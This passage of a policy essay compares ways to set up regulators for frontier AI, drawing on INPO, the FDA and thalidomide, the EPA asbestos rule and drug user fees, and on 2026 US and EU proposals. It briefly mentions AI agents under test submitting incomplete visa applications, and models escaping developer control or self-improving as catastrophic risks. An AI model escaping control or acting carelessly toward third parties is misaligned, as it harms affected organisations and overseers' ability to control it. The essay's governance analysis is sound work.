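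Both explanations may be partly right. The fault was certainly real. A Pentagon system that processed satellite intelligence failed for several hours that night. In Sheffield, England, a hospital program miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them were wrongly told that they had a low risk of carrying a baby with Down's syndrome. These failures do not show that $100 billion was the right amount to spend. Comparing similar organisations that had and had not repaired their systems might have come closer to settling the question, but nobody planned such a study in time. A body whose success will look like a false alarm should at least record in advance which faults its tests found and what each would have done if left unrepaired.

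The council also had two unusual advantages. Everyone knew the date the harm would occur, and hardly anyone stood to gain from leaving the fault in place.

### An industry body with an insurer behind it

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. The president's commission found that a similar valve failure had occurred at an Ohio plant 18 months earlier, and that the lesson had never reached the operators in Pennsylvania. The commission told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. By December the power companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta, and every US company with a nuclear plant joined.

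INPO sends teams of experienced engineers and operators, some borrowed from other companies, to spend about two weeks at a plant and grade it. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how the industry's chief executives meet behind closed doors once a year and learn how one another's plants did, so an executive with a bad plant has to face the few dozen people whose opinion matters most to his career.

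Embarrassment would probably have worn off if the companies had not also had a financial stake in each other's safety. A 1975 law required the owners of all other reactors to contribute up to $5 million per reactor if an accident cost more than the private insurance on the reactor involved. In 1980 the companies also set up a mutual insurer that covered the cost of buying electricity while a plant was shut down, but only for INPO members. Most of the companies had a regional monopoly at the time, so they lost no customers by helping a badly run plant elsewhere improve.

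Even so, peer pressure sometimes failed. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses the plants, ordered it to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The company listened to INPO only after that order. INPO wrote a scathing assessment for the company's directors, and the chairman and the president both left soon afterwards.

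Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by 1990. INPO deserves some of the credit, but the commission was tightening its own rules in the same years, and nobody can cleanly separate the two effects. INPO keeps its plant reports confidential, which makes staff more candid with its inspectors but prevents the public from checking the grades.

### Existing regulators take on AI

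Most governments have made existing bodies responsible for governing AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reviews the laws, guidance and strategies on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions, including the European Union but not the United States or China. These documents name 144 ministries, regulators and other public bodies with some part in governing AI. Governments created only 31 of them for AI. The 144 include 53 ministries or departments, 33 regulators of a particular sector such as banking, and nine dedicated AI regulators.

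Five of the nine bodies called regulators, including UK AISI, have no enforcement powers. Only four of the 31 bodies created for AI have them: the EU AI Office, two bodies in the United Arab Emirates, and a Kenyan commissioner's office that exists only in a bill. These counts come from a working paper and cover only formal powers, so a body with strong powers would score the same with three employees as with three hundred.

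The preference for existing bodies makes some sense. A financial supervisor already has a register of firms, staff who visit them and a licence it can take away. Schwab and colleagues found five sets of AI guidance for the financial sector. None creates a statutory duty, but 15 of the 21 provisions in this guidance come from a body that could act against a firm that ignored them. An expert who reviewed the Emirati entries thought the central bank's guidance works like binding law in practice, since a bank that disregards it could lose its licence. NIH had similar power over the scientists it funded.

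It also has a similar limit. A bank supervisor can tell a bank how to use an AI model but has no authority over the company that built the model. Across all the sector-specific documents, Schwab and colleagues found four provisions that call for evaluating the model itself, and none are enforceable. Existing reporting channels also keep their original triggers, so if an AI system does something dangerous without leaking personal data, interrupting a service or making a suspicious payment, there may be no duty to report it.

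### A task force with 120 days

The US government has chosen a body that looks more like the Year 2000 council. On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, using the name he prefers for AI, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office among the other members. The group reports to the president and his chief of staff.

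It has 120 days to assess the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the federal government should do, so its report would be due around 1 February 2027 if the 120 days began with the announcement. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, citing the Wall Street Journal's account of the charter, says the force is to review how the government learns of hacks and other incidents and suggest how it could respond better under existing legal authority. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* reports that officials expected the force to leave the management of risk mainly to industry, and that it may continue past its deadline or hand its functions to an agency.

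Trump did not say what powers the force would have, as The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) pointed out the next day. Clayton has since sounded more like a regulator. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), he says that Americans want to know the government is requiring AI developers to deal with any harm they cause, and that the force is considering mandatory incident reports. As an example, he said that AI agents Anthropic was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website, and that the government had told the company to help the affected organisations repair their systems. A call from the director of national intelligence will get a company's attention, but Clayton did not cite a power to compel Anthropic, and it is unclear what he could have done if it had refused.

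The Justice Department, which can at least bring cases, set up a companion task force by a memorandum of 13 October and announced it on 5 November. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes a group that coordinates investigations and lawsuits involving AI across the department and recommends which should come first. Its stated concerns are misuse by foreign states, criminals and fraudsters, and the protection of America's lead in the technology. Prosecutors usually act after the harm is done, though, so the task force does little for response time unless the prospect of a case deters somebody.

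Clayton's new force is less well placed than Koskinen's council, which had to deal with a fault that engineers already knew how to repair. The force has to work out what the problem is while also keeping the country ahead of its rivals, and Clayton has the intelligence agencies to run as well. But if the force's report ends by proposing a permanent body and the powers it would need, the choice of a temporary office would look sensible, since only 120 days would have been lost.

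### An accord and a market for auditors

Five days before the force's announcement, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the accord is voluntary and adds no regulatory requirements. Each company promises to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of getting problems fixed. Trump called these promises "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the accord as telling the companies to "police yourselves".

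Self-policing by an industry deserves consideration because INPO already does it. However, INPO's grades can shame any plant because a single inspector applies the same standards to all of them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the White House accord does not set up a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method, although the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. Two companies could therefore pass audits that measured different things. The accord also has no insurer that could refuse cover and no regulator that could shut anything down.

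A catastrophe at one AI developer would probably bring strict rules on all of them, much as one melted reactor threatened the whole nuclear industry. But AI developers compete for the same customers, unlike the power companies, which were regional monopolies. An AI developer that delays a model after a bad audit may therefore lose business to the competitor that supplied the criticism.

California has tried to improve the auditors rather than the promises. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 requires anyone who audits an AI system for compliance with state law to register with a state agency from 1 January 2029. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, held material responsibility at the audited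 company for the subject of the audit. They must keep their reports for ten years. The agency can remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. SB 813 adds a voluntary higher grade, the "independent verification organisation", for auditors who can show expertise in AI risks.

Neither law requires a developer to have an audit. The main incentive is that a company sued over harm from its model can cite an audit under SB 813, which a court may treat as relevant but not conclusive. That might persuade a cautious company to get an audit, but a reckless one can go without. Illinois also gives private auditors a role in a 2026 law, SB 315.

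CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, saying that industry can't be left to "simply grade its own homework". An outside auditor solves this only if giving a bad grade doesn't threaten the auditor's income. In Gujarat it did, because the factories chose and paid their auditors. For some factories, researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent teams to repeat some of the measurements. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) found that these auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit. California could add similar rules for any audit it comes to rely on.

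The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both laws because they would create a separate Californian regime while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported them. Newsom evidently thought the timetable was too slow, because nine days after signing the laws he ordered the agency to open the register in 2027 and to publish the criteria for the higher grade by 1 May of that year. He also asked for expert advice by 16 November 2026 on stationing verifiers inside AI companies and on a government-verifiable "kill switch" for the most advanced models.

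### Successes picked with hindsight

The four historical bodies are on this list partly because they are famous, and they are famous partly because things went well. Nobody keeps a register of every committee and task force that started quickly, so the share that succeeded can't be calculated. But for each of the four, it is easy to find a similar body that disappointed, and comparing the two gives some idea of when that form is suitable.

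NIH also houses the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a committee on biological research that could be misused. In July 2014, when NIH replaced 11 of the board's members, the board had not met since late 2012. The government had kept deciding which risky experiments to fund during that time. A committee inside an agency suits a danger that comes from people who need the agency's money or permission. Its approval needs to be required for regular decisions, because otherwise officials can forget to call a meeting.

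A contracted centre can start work within weeks, but it can also stop within days. In April 2025 the non-profit MITRE warned that its federal contract to run the worldwide catalogue of software flaws would expire the next day. The government extended it at the last minute, for 11 months. This form works where most people want to fix the problem and mainly lack the information or skill to do it. It needs a contract that lasts longer than one budget cycle.

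President Bush opened an Office of Homeland Security 27 days after the attacks of September 2001 and put Tom Ridge, a former governor, in charge. Ridge could advise the president directly but had no control over other departments' budgets, and the departments resisted his plan to merge the agencies that guard the border. The following year, Congress replaced most of this arrangement with the Department of Homeland Security. A coordinating office works better when the agencies around it already have the necessary powers and agree on the task. It should also have an end date, so that nobody treats it as a permanent solution.

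The chemical industry began its own safety programme, Responsible Care, in the United States in 1988, after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared companies inside and outside the programme and found that members were reducing their pollution more slowly than non-members. At the time, members faced no real penalty for doing nothing, so a company could join for the reputation alone. An industry body is worth supporting if one member's accident would harm all the others, if members have much to lose by leaving, and if a regulator is ready to act when persuasion fails.

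Using an existing regulator is quickest when the danger arises in an activity it already licenses, such as lending or medicine. But that regulator is poorly suited to overseeing the underlying AI model unless a legislature extends its authority to the developer.

The companies that build the most advanced models mostly spend their own money, compete hard with one another and can leave a voluntary accord without losing their insurance. Borrowed pressure is therefore weak where a government would most want to use it, and a body with authority over these companies will probably need a statute. In the meantime, a lack of powers would matter least for a technical centre on the CERT model, because it mainly needs people to send it reports. In the twenty jurisdictions they studied, Schwab and colleagues found no body responsible for combining incident reports from different developers, so a failure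 that appears in several companies' models at once could go unnoticed.

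## Writing the mandate and the powers

Three clauses in the statute that sets up a regulator largely determine what it can do in practice. The *burden of proof* determines whether the company must show that its product is safe or the regulator must show that it is dangerous. The *standard of evidence* determines how much they have to show. The *default rule* determines what happens when a deadline is missed.

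Clauses that assign the burden of proof matter most when nobody knows much about a product. Without enough evidence either way, the product stays off the market if the company has to prove it safe, but stays on sale if the regulator has to prove it dangerous. The United States has used the first rule for medicines and the second for industrial chemicals.

### Sixty days to object

The 1938 drug law put the burden of proof on the company, which had to send its safety tests to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). But the application took effect automatically on the sixtieth day after filing unless the FDA objected, so a drug could reach the market because no official had acted on it in time. The agency could extend the wait to 180 days by written notice, and it had to offer the company a hearing before refusing the application.

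In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide, a sedative that had been on sale in West Germany since 1957 and was taken by many pregnant women for morning sickness. The agency gave the file to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had joined the month before. She thought the clinical reports were more like testimonials than studies. In November, shortly before the sixty-day review period ran out, she told the company that its application was incomplete. An incomplete application did not count as filed, so legally the sixty days had never started. When Merrell sent more material, a new period began, and Kelsey again found the application incomplete.

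She kept this up for over a year, while Merrell's staff telephoned, visited and complained to her superiors. Early in 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed numb hands and feet after taking the drug for months. She asked Merrell about nerve damage, and then asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. In November 1961 the German paediatrician Widukind Lenz linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, and the German manufacturer withdrew it within days. Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962. By the usual estimate, the drug injured more than 10,000 children worldwide.

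Kelsey could block the drug because the company had not shown it to be safe. She did not have to prove that it was dangerous, and she did not yet know about the birth defects. The default rule worked against her, though, and she got around it by reading the word "filed" in a way that a less stubborn reviewer might not have tried.

The law also let companies give unapproved drugs to doctors for experiments, with hardly any supervision, and Kelsey could not prevent this. Merrell had sent out more than 2.5 million thalidomide tablets this way. The FDA later counted 17 affected children in the United States, including some whose mothers had obtained the drug abroad.

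A newspaper story about Kelsey in July 1962 revived a drug bill that had stalled in the Senate, and President Kennedy signed it that October. From then on, a company could not sell a new drug until the FDA approved it. The agency still had a 180-day deadline, but missing it no longer allowed the company to sell the drug. Companies also had to show in controlled studies that a drug worked and notify the FDA before testing it on people.

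### What the new default cost

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) that the amendments did more harm than good. The number of new drugs introduced each year had fallen by more than half, and he thought patients lost more from missing or late medicines than they gained from being spared useless ones. His estimate of the law's effect is open to doubt because the number of new drugs also fell in Britain, which had not passed the same law. But he was right that holding a product back can harm people, and that they seldom know they have lost anything. Slow reviews remained a complaint until 1992, when Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers.

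Whether a regulator should release new products by default or hold them for review depends partly on how many are dangerous. Suppose, using invented figures, that one new product in 100 is dangerous and would do $10 billion of harm before anyone withdrew it, and that holding a harmless product for review costs the public $50 million in lost benefits. The expected harm from releasing 100 products is then $10 billion. Holding them all costs about $5 billion, assuming the review catches the dangerous one. If only one product in 500 is dangerous, the expected harm from 100 releases falls to $2 billion, and releasing them is cheaper. The two costs are equal when about one product in 200 is dangerous.

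Nobody has a reliable figure for the share of AI models that are dangerous or for the harm one might do. People who disagree about the right default for AI are therefore often disagreeing about these two numbers. No past model has caused a catastrophe, but that does not settle what share of more capable models would be dangerous.

### Thirty-five years to ban asbestos

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let some 60,000 chemicals already in use stay on sale unless the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made a rule against them. To make such a rule, the EPA had to show that a chemical posed an "unreasonable risk" and choose the "least burdensome" restriction that gave adequate protection. A court could strike the rule down if "substantial evidence" did not support it. A manufacturer of a new chemical had to give the EPA 90 days' notice and could start production if the agency did nothing,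 much as drug companies could before 1962.

Asbestos was about the easiest case the EPA could have picked, since doctors had known for decades that the fibres cause cancer. The agency announced in 1979 that it was considering a rule, compiled a record of some 45,000 pages, and in July 1989 banned nearly all asbestos products in stages. It estimated that the ban would save 148 to 202 lives, depending on how it valued future benefits, and would cost $450 million to $800 million.

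In October 1991 a federal appeals court struck down most of the EPA's asbestos rule in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. The court objected mainly that the agency had compared a complete ban with doing nothing, without working out what milder measures would achieve for each product. It also faulted the agency for paying too little attention to the dangers of substitutes. For example, the EPA had evidence that brakes without asbestos might cause more road deaths. And the court thought some of the bans cost far too much. It estimated that the bans on pipes, shingles and roof coatings would cost $200 million to $300 million to save about seven lives, or roughly $30 million to $40 million per life.

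The criticism of the bans on individual products had some merit, but the rule as a whole cost about $2 million to $5 million per life saved, on the EPA's figures. The statute required the agency to justify every ban against every weaker alternative, so the manufacturers only had to point to comparisons it had not made. The only bans that survived were those on new uses and on a few products that companies had already stopped making. The EPA did not try to ban another existing chemical under that section of the statute for the next 25 years.

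Congress changed the clauses in June 2016 and removed the "least burdensome" requirement. The EPA must now ignore cost when it decides whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk, though it still weighs costs when it chooses how to address that risk. A new chemical can no longer go into production just because the agency missed its deadline.

Existing chemicals, however, still stay on sale unless the EPA restricts them. The law gives the agency deadlines for studying a chemical and then for restricting it, but if the agency misses them, the usual remedy is a lawsuit. In 2016, the EPA chose asbestos as one of the first ten chemicals to study. It finished its study of chrysotile, the only form companies still imported, at the end of 2020. It issued a ban in March 2024, 35 years after its first attempt, and gave some chlorine plants up to 12 years to comply.

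Companies challenged the new rule, and the case went to the same appeals court that had struck down the old one. In June 2025 the EPA told the court it would reconsider the ban, which it expected to take about 30 months. In July, after public criticism, it reversed itself and said it would defend the rule, which had stayed in force. The 2016 reform kept the requirement for substantial evidence, so the agency has to meet that standard again.

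### Numbers in the statute or definitions an agency can change

A statute also has to define what it covers. The legislature can write a number into the text or let an agency set and revise the definition. A number lets a company check for itself whether the law applies and gives lobbyists fewer occasions to press for an exemption. But the number becomes outdated quickly, as California's $100 million threshold would have within months if the governor had signed that bill.

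An agency can revise a definition faster than a legislature can, though it may also fail to produce one. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) gives the example of a 2022 law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed it, there was still no settled definition of the incidents that companies must report.

The European Union's AI Act combines a numerical threshold with regulatory discretion. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, and the developer must argue otherwise. The European Commission can raise or lower this threshold unless the European Parliament or the member states veto the change. It can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if the model is capable enough.

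A bipartisan American bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times as many. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the threshold by regulation but could not lower it. This restriction is hard to reconcile with the rest of the clause, which directs the Under Secretary to allow for improvements in algorithms and hardware. Such improvements are usually a reason to lower a threshold, because they let developers get the same abilities with less computing power. Suppose the computing power needed for a given ability halves each year. A developer who needs 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations today, just enough for the law to apply, would need 0.6 × 10²⁶ next year and could build an equally dangerous model outside the law. Only Congress could then lower the threshold to cover that model.

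A one-way power does protect small developers from an official who wants to extend the law to them. A legislature worried about this could let the agency lower the threshold only to a fixed floor, or require it to get Congress's consent before going below a certain point.

Letting an agency define terms became riskier in the United States on 28 June 2024, when the Supreme Court ended *Chevron deference* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Under that doctrine, which dated from *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* in 1984, courts accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if the reading was reasonable. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means, though they may find the agency's view persuasive.

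Congress can still delegate after the decision. If a statute expressly authorises an agency to define a term, courts must respect that choice and check only that the agency stayed within its limits and reasoned sensibly. Courts also still defer to the agency on questions of fact, such as what a test of a model found. But the agency can no longer count on a court to accept its reading when it stretches an old or vague word to cover a new technology. The Court had already required clear authorisation from Congress for very consequential policies in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022).

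A drafter should therefore write out each delegation. The FRONTIER Act does this in several places. For example, it gives the Under Secretary 180 days to set criteria for deciding when a change to a model is large enough to require a new assessment. But the bill's emergency powers depend on the word "imminent", which it explains only as "present or impending". It gives nobody the task of defining the word further, so that would fall to a judge. Some of the delegations also refer to lettered subsections of the definitions, but those subsections are numbered in the published text. A court would probably see what Congress meant, but a company's lawyers will look for errors like this.

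### What the EU AI Office can demand

Under all three main arrangements for AI in Europe and the United States, a developer may release a model unless somebody stops it. The arrangements differ in what the government has to do to stop a release and in what happens if it does nothing. The table compares the EU's law, the FRONTIER Act and a framework that OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) set out on 2 June.

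| | EU AI Act | OpenAI's proposal | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before release** | The developer assesses and reduces systemic risks | A federal centre tests the most capable models | The developer publishes a report on the model |
| **Who can stop a release** | The European Commission | Nobody at the centre | The Secretary of Commerce |
| **Condition for stopping it** | "Necessary and appropriate" | None | An imminent catastrophic risk |
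| **If the government does nothing** | The model stays on sale | The developer may release it without penalty | The model stays on sale, and any order expires |

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission gained the powers to enforce them only on 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

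A case would normally begin with a binding request for information, which has to state its legal basis, its purpose, what the developer must supply and the deadline. If the answers are not enough, the office can demand access to the model, including its source code, and test it. The Commission can then require the developer to comply with the law, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

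The same maximum fine applies to a developer that ignores a request or sends a misleading or incomplete answer. For a company with revenue of €20 billion, the fine could reach €600 million. This partly makes up for a default that favours release, because a developer risks a fine if it tries to protect a model by withholding information from the office. The office still needs to know what to ask for and have staff to read the replies.

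The article oddly sets a looser condition for much harsher measures. The Commission needs a "serious and substantiated concern" from an evaluation before it can require a developer to reduce a risk, but it can require a withdrawal or recall whenever that step is necessary and appropriate. Judges may read the stricter condition into both, and a developer facing a recall would certainly argue that they should.

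### An evaluator that cannot say no

OpenAI's proposal would give the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) a permanent legal basis, more money and faster hiring. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, the most capable models would have to go through its evaluation before public release. CAISI would recommend safeguards, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response to them. But CAISI could not approve or block the release. If it missed a deadline for any reason, including a shortage of staff or hardware, the developer could go ahead without penalty.

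This would give CAISI less power than the FDA had in 1938, when it could at least refuse an application. OpenAI defends the proposal by arguing that companies improve models through frequent releases and that no single institution should be the gatekeeper. The deadline also reflects a sensible worry that a centre with no time limit and few staff could hold up a useful model for a year without having to say that it was unsafe.

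Khan, who reviewed the proposal for the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that the evaluation would bind developers only to the extent that CAISI could keep up with their releases. Suppose CAISI has three teams, each evaluation takes 30 days, and the deadline is also 30 days. If five companies submit models in the same week, two can release theirs untested when the deadline passes. A Congress that disliked the evaluations could disable them by cutting CAISI's budget, without repealing the requirement.

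The proposal leaves open when the period would start and whether an incomplete submission would stop it. Kelsey's experience suggests these details can matter as much as the length of the deadline. At a minimum, the period should run only while the evaluator has working access to the finished model and all the documents it has requested. The statute could also allow one extension if the evaluator gives its reasons in writing, and let the developer release the model to a limited group of users if the evaluator still hadn't finished. That would keep some pressure on the evaluator without allowing full release because of its delay.

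Eight days after OpenAI published its blueprint, its competitor Anthropic proposed something closer to aviation regulation. As Khan describes it, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. That would be a real power to refuse, but it requires tests that can show whether a model is dangerous. Khan notes that there are no agreed methods for measuring a loss of human control, or *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Without such methods, requiring developers to prove safety would amount to a ban, while requiring the government to prove danger would let developers release anything.

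### Orders that expire

Jay Obernolte and Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, according to Obernolte's office (2026). Developers would have to publish a report on each new frontier model, and those that spend heavily enough would also need a risk plan and an annual audit. The largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, would have to hire a licensed private verifier. The verifier would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

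The verifier could lose its licence if models it had passed turned out to be badly protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. But victims of a catastrophe could recover damages from the verifier only for death or serious injury, and only with "clear and convincing evidence" of wilful misconduct. That standard is much harder to meet than the usual civil one, which requires a claim to be more likely true than not. The fear of losing a licence would therefore have to provide nearly all the deterrence that lawsuits provide in other professions.

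The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". Including internal use avoids the gap that let Merrell distribute its tablets. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a particular kind of danger, such as help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escape from the developer's control.

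The Secretary must show at a hearing that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill does not define the phrase. A court might borrow the definition in federal contracting rules, which is a low standard: information sufficient to support a reasonable belief that something happened. A judge could then overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary or unlawful. That test should be easier for the government to meet than the "substantial evidence" test in the asbestos case, which the appeals court regarded as more demanding.

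The default rule is much less favourable to the government. The Secretary can issue a provisional order at once, even without notice if the danger leaves no time for it, but the order lasts at most 45 days. A developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. If both take all the time they have, the decision comes on day 40, which leaves five days to issue a final order, because the Secretary can issue one only while the provisional order is in force. If the Secretary misses that deadline, the developer can resume, and a second provisional order requires materially different facts. Even a final order lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new finding.

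Expiry dates make sense for a power this broad because they force officials to keep justifying it. They would also offer some protection against unexplained orders like the one against Anthropic in June 2026. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office (2026) describes the new procedure as the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. An official who gave a different reason could still restrict a model under other laws.

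The bill lacks a strong measure for the period before a danger becomes imminent. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers and welcomed the bill, asked for more tools to make companies close gaps in their protection early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". With dangerous software, the time between "not yet imminent" and "too late" may be short. The bill could reasonably add an order requiring a developer to fix a deficiency within a set time. The order would require weaker evidence than a suspension, and failure to comply would lead to a restriction on the model.

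The original bill would also stop states from enforcing their own rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. It does not delay this ban, although developers would have up to a year to publish their federal risk plans. Khan warned of a similar gap in OpenAI's blueprint, in which state law would disappear before a federal replacement could function. The simplest fix is to let each state rule lapse only when the federal duty that replaces it takes effect.

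This may no longer be necessary if Trahan's changes succeed. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November she released an outline of a new version that would let more protective state laws stand. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the revised bill would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement. She had not published the full text by late November. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and she may go ahead without him.

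The bill as introduced has 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that Obernolte hoped in September for a hearing in November and a full House vote in December. But the only action listed in LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) is the bill's referral to two committees on the day it was introduced. Bills that have not passed both chambers when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 lapse and must be reintroduced.

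## Paying for the body

Under OpenAI's proposal, whoever set the evaluators' budget would largely decide whether the law worked. Most public bodies have a milder form of this weakness, and its severity depends on where their money comes from.

| Source | Speed | Stability | Who gains influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly appropriation, a sum the legislature votes each year | Often more than a year for a new task | One vote can end it | Legislators who write the budget |
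| Industry fees | Slow to set up, then grows with the workload | Good while companies apply and the law allows the fees | The companies that pay |
| A levy or fund outside the yearly budget | Arrives on a schedule or on request | Good until the law changes | The head of the body, and whoever appoints that person |
| Emergency reserve | Days, if it holds any money | Poor, because it runs down when several emergencies coincide | Officials who can declare an emergency |

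### An office that lost its budget

In the United States, an agency starts preparing its budget request well over a year before the money arrives. If Congress has not agreed a budget by 1 October, it usually extends the previous year's funding temporarily, which normally rules out new activities. Without an extension, much of the government's work stops, as it did for 43 days in the autumn of 2025.

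The Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Budget* (2025) explains that a yearly vote on an agency's funding lets legislators review its performance, move money between its tasks and forbid particular activities. They can also use the vote to close the agency without changing the law that created it.

The Office of Technology Assessment is the best-known case. Congress founded it in 1972 to advise its committees on science and technology, under a board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party. Over 23 years it published about 750 reports, on subjects from missile defence to genetic testing. By 1995 it had about 200 staff and a budget of $22 million.

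Republicans won both chambers in November 1994 on a promise of smaller government, and they wanted to start by cutting Congress's own spending. Critics also complained that the Office of Technology Assessment took so long over its reports that some arrived after the relevant vote. Amo Houghton, a Republican from New York, persuaded the House to keep a reduced version of the office. The Senate would not agree, and the final budget provided only enough money to close the office, which shut on 29 September 1995.

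Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created the Office of Technology Assessment, so the office still has a mandate but no staff. Critics fairly complained that its reports were slow, but Congress could have asked for shorter ones. Its main weakness was probably that it served only congressional committees, so no company or patient group lost anything obvious when it closed. Its two-party board protected it against charges of bias but not against budget cuts.

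### Deadlines that drug companies paid for

In the late 1980s the FDA took a median of 29 months to decide on a new medicine. It blamed a shortage of reviewers and estimated that each month of delay cost the manufacturer $10 million. The Congressional Research Service's *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act* (2008) describes the 1992 bargain that followed. Drug companies had generally opposed fees because they thought the Treasury might keep the money. They agreed to pay once the government promised that fees would add to public funding, and the FDA accepted targets for how quickly it would decide. According to BIO (2026), the biotechnology industry's trade association, companies also insisted that the fees be reasonable and that all the money go towards improving reviews.

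Companies paid a fee for each application and yearly fees for each factory and each product. Each of the three kinds of fee was meant to raise a third of the total. The application fee was about $100,000 in 1993 and nearly $1.2 million by 2008. If a month's delay really cost a company $10 million, it would recover the 1993 fee if the review ended seven hours sooner, and the 2008 fee if it ended three and a half days sooner.

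By 1997 the FDA was supposed to decide on 90 percent of standard applications within 12 months and 90 percent of priority applications, those for drugs that might be a significant advance, within six. The decision could be a refusal, and missing the deadline did not put the drug on sale, whereas under the 1938 law it would have. But Congress renews the fees for only five years at a time, so the FDA would risk losing the money for its reviewers if it kept missing its targets.

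Reviews became much faster. In the eight years before the fees, approval took about 31.3 months on average, and the yearly average was below 30 months only twice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992*. From 1993 to 1996 the average was about 20.8 months. By 2006 the median was 13 months for standard drugs and six for priority drugs. Approval times had barely improved before 1993, so the extra reviewers probably account for much of the change. The FDA also began to use fees to pay for meetings with companies before they applied, and applications arrived more complete.

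Congress tried to stop the fees from replacing public money by letting the FDA collect them only if its public funding stays at or above its level before the fees, adjusted for inflation. This prevented a collapse in public funding, but the number of staff that public money paid for in the FDA's drug programme still fell from 2,390 in 1992 to 1,772 in 2007, when fees paid for another 1,143. Until 2002 the FDA could not spend the fees on monitoring drugs for side effects after approval. The fees therefore moved the agency's effort towards the work that companies wanted done quickly, without any company having to ask for special treatment.

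By 2012 fees provided 52 percent of the drug programme's money and paid for more than 2,000 staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA)*. BIO's *PDUFA At-a-Glance* (2026) notes that Congress must renew the programme in 2027. Congress left the previous renewal until 30 September 2022, the last day before the fees would have lapsed.

### Approvals just before the deadline

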